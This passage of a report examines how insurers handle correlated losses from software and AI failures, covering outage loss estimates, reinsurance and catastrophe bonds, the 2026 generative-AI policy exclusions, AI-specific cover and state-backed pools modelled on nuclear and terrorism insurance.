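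Fortune (2024) reported an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies about $5.4 billion, most of it uninsured. *A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, put the insured loss worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion and calculated that the outage had affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Many of the affected companies had the chance to recover before their waiting periods ended, because CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update and issued a fix.

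CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion and thought the outage might be the largest insured loss in cyber insurance history. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect had been negligible. This is a reason to doubt the higher figures for Microsoft, but it isn't conclusive, because even a $1 billion loss can look negligible when dozens of insurers share it.

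The Microsoft outage lasted much longer than most waiting periods, yet CyberCube expects it to cost insurers less than the CrowdStrike outage did. The length of an outage evidently matters less than what customers can't do during it. An office without email can still use the phone, but an airline loses money as soon as its check-in computers crash, and a fleet of stalled robotaxis is closer to the airline.

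Guy Carpenter calls medium-sized events of this kind "Kitty Cats", meaning small catastrophes, and counted five between May 2023 and August 2024. It warned that several in one year could cost insurers more than 10% of their premiums, about as much as the single huge event they had been preparing for.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, and its structure determines whether several medium-sized events cause trouble for an insurer. For example, a hypothetical insurer might pay $60 million in claims after each of five outages in a year.

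| The reinsurer covers | After one outage | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of every claim | $24m | $120m |
| The part of any single event above $100m | Nothing | Nothing |
| The part of the year's total above $200m | Nothing | $100m |

An insurer that bought only the second kind would bear the full $300 million. It might also collect nothing after a single much larger outage, because some of these contracts cover only defined events. Guy Carpenter noted after the CrowdStrike outage that contracts differ in how they treat accidents and attacks.

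Insurers and reinsurers don't agree on what counts as one event. PCS, a service that tracks industry losses, counts a cyber incident as a catastrophe only if it affects several policyholders and several insurers, according to Artemis, a news site on insurance investments. The CrowdStrike outage qualified. Payouts depend more on the contract's definition. If the same flaw stops robotaxis in Phoenix on Monday and in Miami on Thursday, this may count as two events under one contract, each too small for a payout, and as a single event under another.

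Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors earn a high interest rate in exchange for the risk of losing some or all of the money they lend if a defined catastrophe happens. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, considers differences in event definitions and exclusions an important obstacle to using these bonds for cyber risk.

Investors in cyber catastrophe bonds seem to have avoided losses from the Microsoft outage. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports Euler ILS's view that industry losses of up to $1 billion would be well below the level at which these bonds start to pay. Evans (2026), in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, reports that the insurer Beazley returned to investors on 23 November, eleven days after the outage began,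 to seek at least another $200 million of this cover.

Another type of bond avoids arguments over lost income by paying according to a measurement. The Cumulus Re bond protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against accumulated losses from an outage at a major US cloud provider. According to Artemis, earlier issues paid only if certain cloud services in certain US regions were down for more than 24 hours. Exchange Online's customers were affected for 23 hours and 50 minutes. The bond probably wouldn't have paid in any case, because it covers cloud infrastructure and not email. But with a fixed threshold, the reinsurer would get nothing for an outage of that length, even though it costs customers almost as much as one lasting 20 minutes longer.

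### The AI exclusions of 2026

Insurers can limit accumulation more simply by refusing to cover losses from AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026.

| Verisk form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation |
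| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only harms such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Injury and property damage |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which Verisk defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video and code.

Some insurers wanted broader exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. It defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

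The newspaper also reported that Chubb would cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, such as a flaw in one model that affects many clients at once. This exclusion is aimed at accumulation. In the example at the start of this section, an insurer that excluded the 1-in-2,000 shared flaw would still cover 95% of the expected losses and would no longer risk a year with $1 billion in losses.

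The results can seem arbitrary to customers. Suppose a shop's AI agent pays out $1,000 in false refunds. The insurer pays if the shop set the agent up badly, but not if a faulty update caused the same loss at 500 shops, even though the shop could not have prevented it. The shop may not know which case applies until the agent's supplier has finished investigating.

### Would a robotaxi or a robot fall within the wording?

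Verisk's forms probably change little for an ordinary robotaxi crash. General liability policies normally already exclude cars, so the operator claims on its motor policy, which these forms don't apply to. The products liability form matters more, because the company that wrote the driving software may need its products policy when a victim or a motor insurer sues it.

The dispute would then depend on whether the steering path that a neural network produces from camera images counts as one of the "responses". The network does respond to the images, but Verisk's examples are all things that people read, watch, listen to or run on a computer, and a steering path isn't. US courts generally interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, so a conventional driving system has a good chance of staying covered.

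A pavement delivery robot is more exposed because it may not count as a car and its operator may depend on general liability cover. The argument about "responses" also applies if the robot steers with a conventional vision system, but the insurer has a much better case if the robot uses a language model to interpret an unusual street.

This means an operator could lose insurance by adding a safety measure. In the AESOP drone system, a language model chooses where to land after an alarm. If the model sends the drone to a crowded car park, any resulting injury arises out of generative AI on almost any reading. The same drone without this fallback might crash more often but keep its cover.

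The exclusion might even apply to a robot with no AI on board. Many US courts read "arising out of" broadly, so if a coding agent wrote part of its braking software and the brakes failed, an insurer could argue that any resulting injury arose out of generative AI.

Berkley's definition covers a robotaxi, because the car infers decisions from its sensor data. But Berkley wrote the exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefit plans, and these policies usually exclude bodily injury already. The exclusion would matter if a robotaxi company's managers hid a crash, as Cruise's did in 2023, and shareholders sued the directors over it. The directors might then have to pay for their own defence.

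### Are insurers using the exclusions?

There is much less evidence that insurers use these exclusions than that the exclusions are available. A regulator's approval allows an insurer to add an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it, and Verisk's forms are optional. AIG told the Financial Times that it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions it had proposed. The reported terms at Chubb are somewhat better evidence because they describe what the insurer was willing to cover, but they don't show how many clients accepted them.

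Competition may be slowing the adoption of AI exclusions. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes falling cyber insurance prices and insurers widening their cover, including for failures at outside suppliers. An insurer that adds a broad AI exclusion may lose the client to one that doesn't. Wider cover also increases accumulation, because more customers can claim for the same supplier's failure.

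A count of renewed policies containing each form, by industry, would show how common each form is. Until insurers or regulators publish one, a company that runs robots has to read the endorsements at the back of its own policies, where insurers put such changes.

### Cover sold specifically for AI

A few insurers cover risks that others want to exclude. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. It pays if an AI system performs worse than its supplier promised, and underwriters examine how the developer built and tested the model before they set a price.

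Armilla, which began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, also tests a model first and uses the result as a baseline. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time in testing and later falls to 85%, the policy could pay. This works well when a model deteriorates at one customer. But if many customers use the same underlying model and its developer releases a bad update, all of them may fall below their baselines on the same day. Spreading cover across models from different developers would reduce this risk less than an underwriter might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

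The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1. Auditors check agents against the standard, which requires, among other things, limits on the tools an agent can use and written plans for handling failures. This gives owners some reason to restrict their agents, since an agent that can do anything its owner can do should fail the audit. Buyers can't calculate from the public material of the start-up, Munich Re or Armilla how much a tested rollback or a backup with a different design would lower the premium.

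Ordinary cyber insurers already commonly ask whether a client keeps its backups disconnected from its main network. They could also ask whether an AI agent's login can delete the backups.

An underwriter who gives every backup full credit could badly misprice the policy. Suppose a company has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and a backup that prevents the loss unless it fails too. If the backup fails in one emergency out of 1,000, the expected loss drops from $10,000 a year to $10. If it has so much in common with the main system that it fails in one emergency out of five, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, or 200 times as much. The underwriter has to find out which kind of backup the client has, and a description on an application form won't be enough.

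Rollback is easier to value because an underwriter can time it. If a company can restore the old version in three hours and its policy has an eight-hour waiting period, the insurer pays nothing for the interruption. The test should use a change that is several months old, because Microsoft's usual tools failed on one that old.

Suppose a robotaxi operator would lose $2 million a week in fares by keeping its cars off freeways, and its insurance covers injuries but not lost fares. The operator would bear the whole loss, even though much of the benefit would go to the insurer through fewer injury claims. Covering part of the lost fares would give the operator a reason to restrict its cars sooner. The insurer would need to cap that coverage, because one flaw could lead every operator using the same software to restrict its cars at once.

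### Pools and state-backed cover

Private insurers may be too small to cover the worst cases. Lloyd's estimated in 2017 that an extreme interruption of cloud services could cost the world between $15 billion and $121 billion, as Actuarial Review reports. If insurers had to pay a tenth of the higher figure, roughly the share in Cyberwrite's stress test, they would owe about $12 billion. That is about three quarters of all cyber premiums worldwide, which Guy Carpenter put at $15.8 billion in 2024.

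Nuclear power offers the best-known precedent. In 1957, US insurers could offer only a small part of the cover a reactor accident might require, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which at first added a government guarantee on top of the private insurance. Today each reactor site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor towards the damages. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any further damages.

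Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance for them. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue. Because disasters are too rare for insurers to learn enough from past claims, Trout expects them to study the causes of accidents and push for stricter rules, as they have in nuclear power.

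The shared levy would work poorly for AI. An accident at one reactor usually leaves the many other operators able to pay. If only five AI developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion. A flaw in a component they all use could also leave every one of them facing its own claims when the levy was due.

In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the state cover losses that no private insurer or developer could. Developers would have to buy this coverage, and the fee would rise with the risk they create. Since nobody has data on such losses, experts, including developers, would estimate the risk in a survey designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

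The main objection to any state guarantee is that it subsidises risk-taking, because a company that knows its losses are capped has less reason to prevent larger ones. A fee that matched the risk would solve this, but experience with nuclear power suggests that such a fee is hard to set. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap on liability was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated about $22 million in 1990. These figures differ by a factor of more than thirty, even though reactors had been running for decades, so a survey about future AI models may produce little more than a guess.

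Terrorism insurance is a more modest precedent. Since 2002 the US government has promised to repay insurers part of their losses from large attacks, currently 80% above a deductible, and Britain has had a similar pool since 1993. The US programme pays only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, which it didn't do even for the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. A programme for AI would need an official to decide whether thousands of errors by one model were a single event, and companies hoping to be paid could put heavy pressure on that official. Because a software fault isn't an attack, the government couldn't simply extend the present programme to cover one.

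Recent outages are weak evidence that a government needs to step in now. Insurers absorbed their losses from the CrowdStrike outage without serious trouble, and early figures for the Microsoft outage are mostly lower. But insurers managed this partly because customers bore most of the cost. A government guarantee for insurers would therefore not help a freight broker whose policy covers only attacks, unless insurers had to offer cover for technical failures in return, as US insurers must for terrorism.

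If a government charged a fee, it could base part of it on things an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can ask the company to move its whole fleet onto slow streets as a test and time how long it takes, but can't calculate the chance of a hidden flaw like the one with the mirrored lorry trailers.
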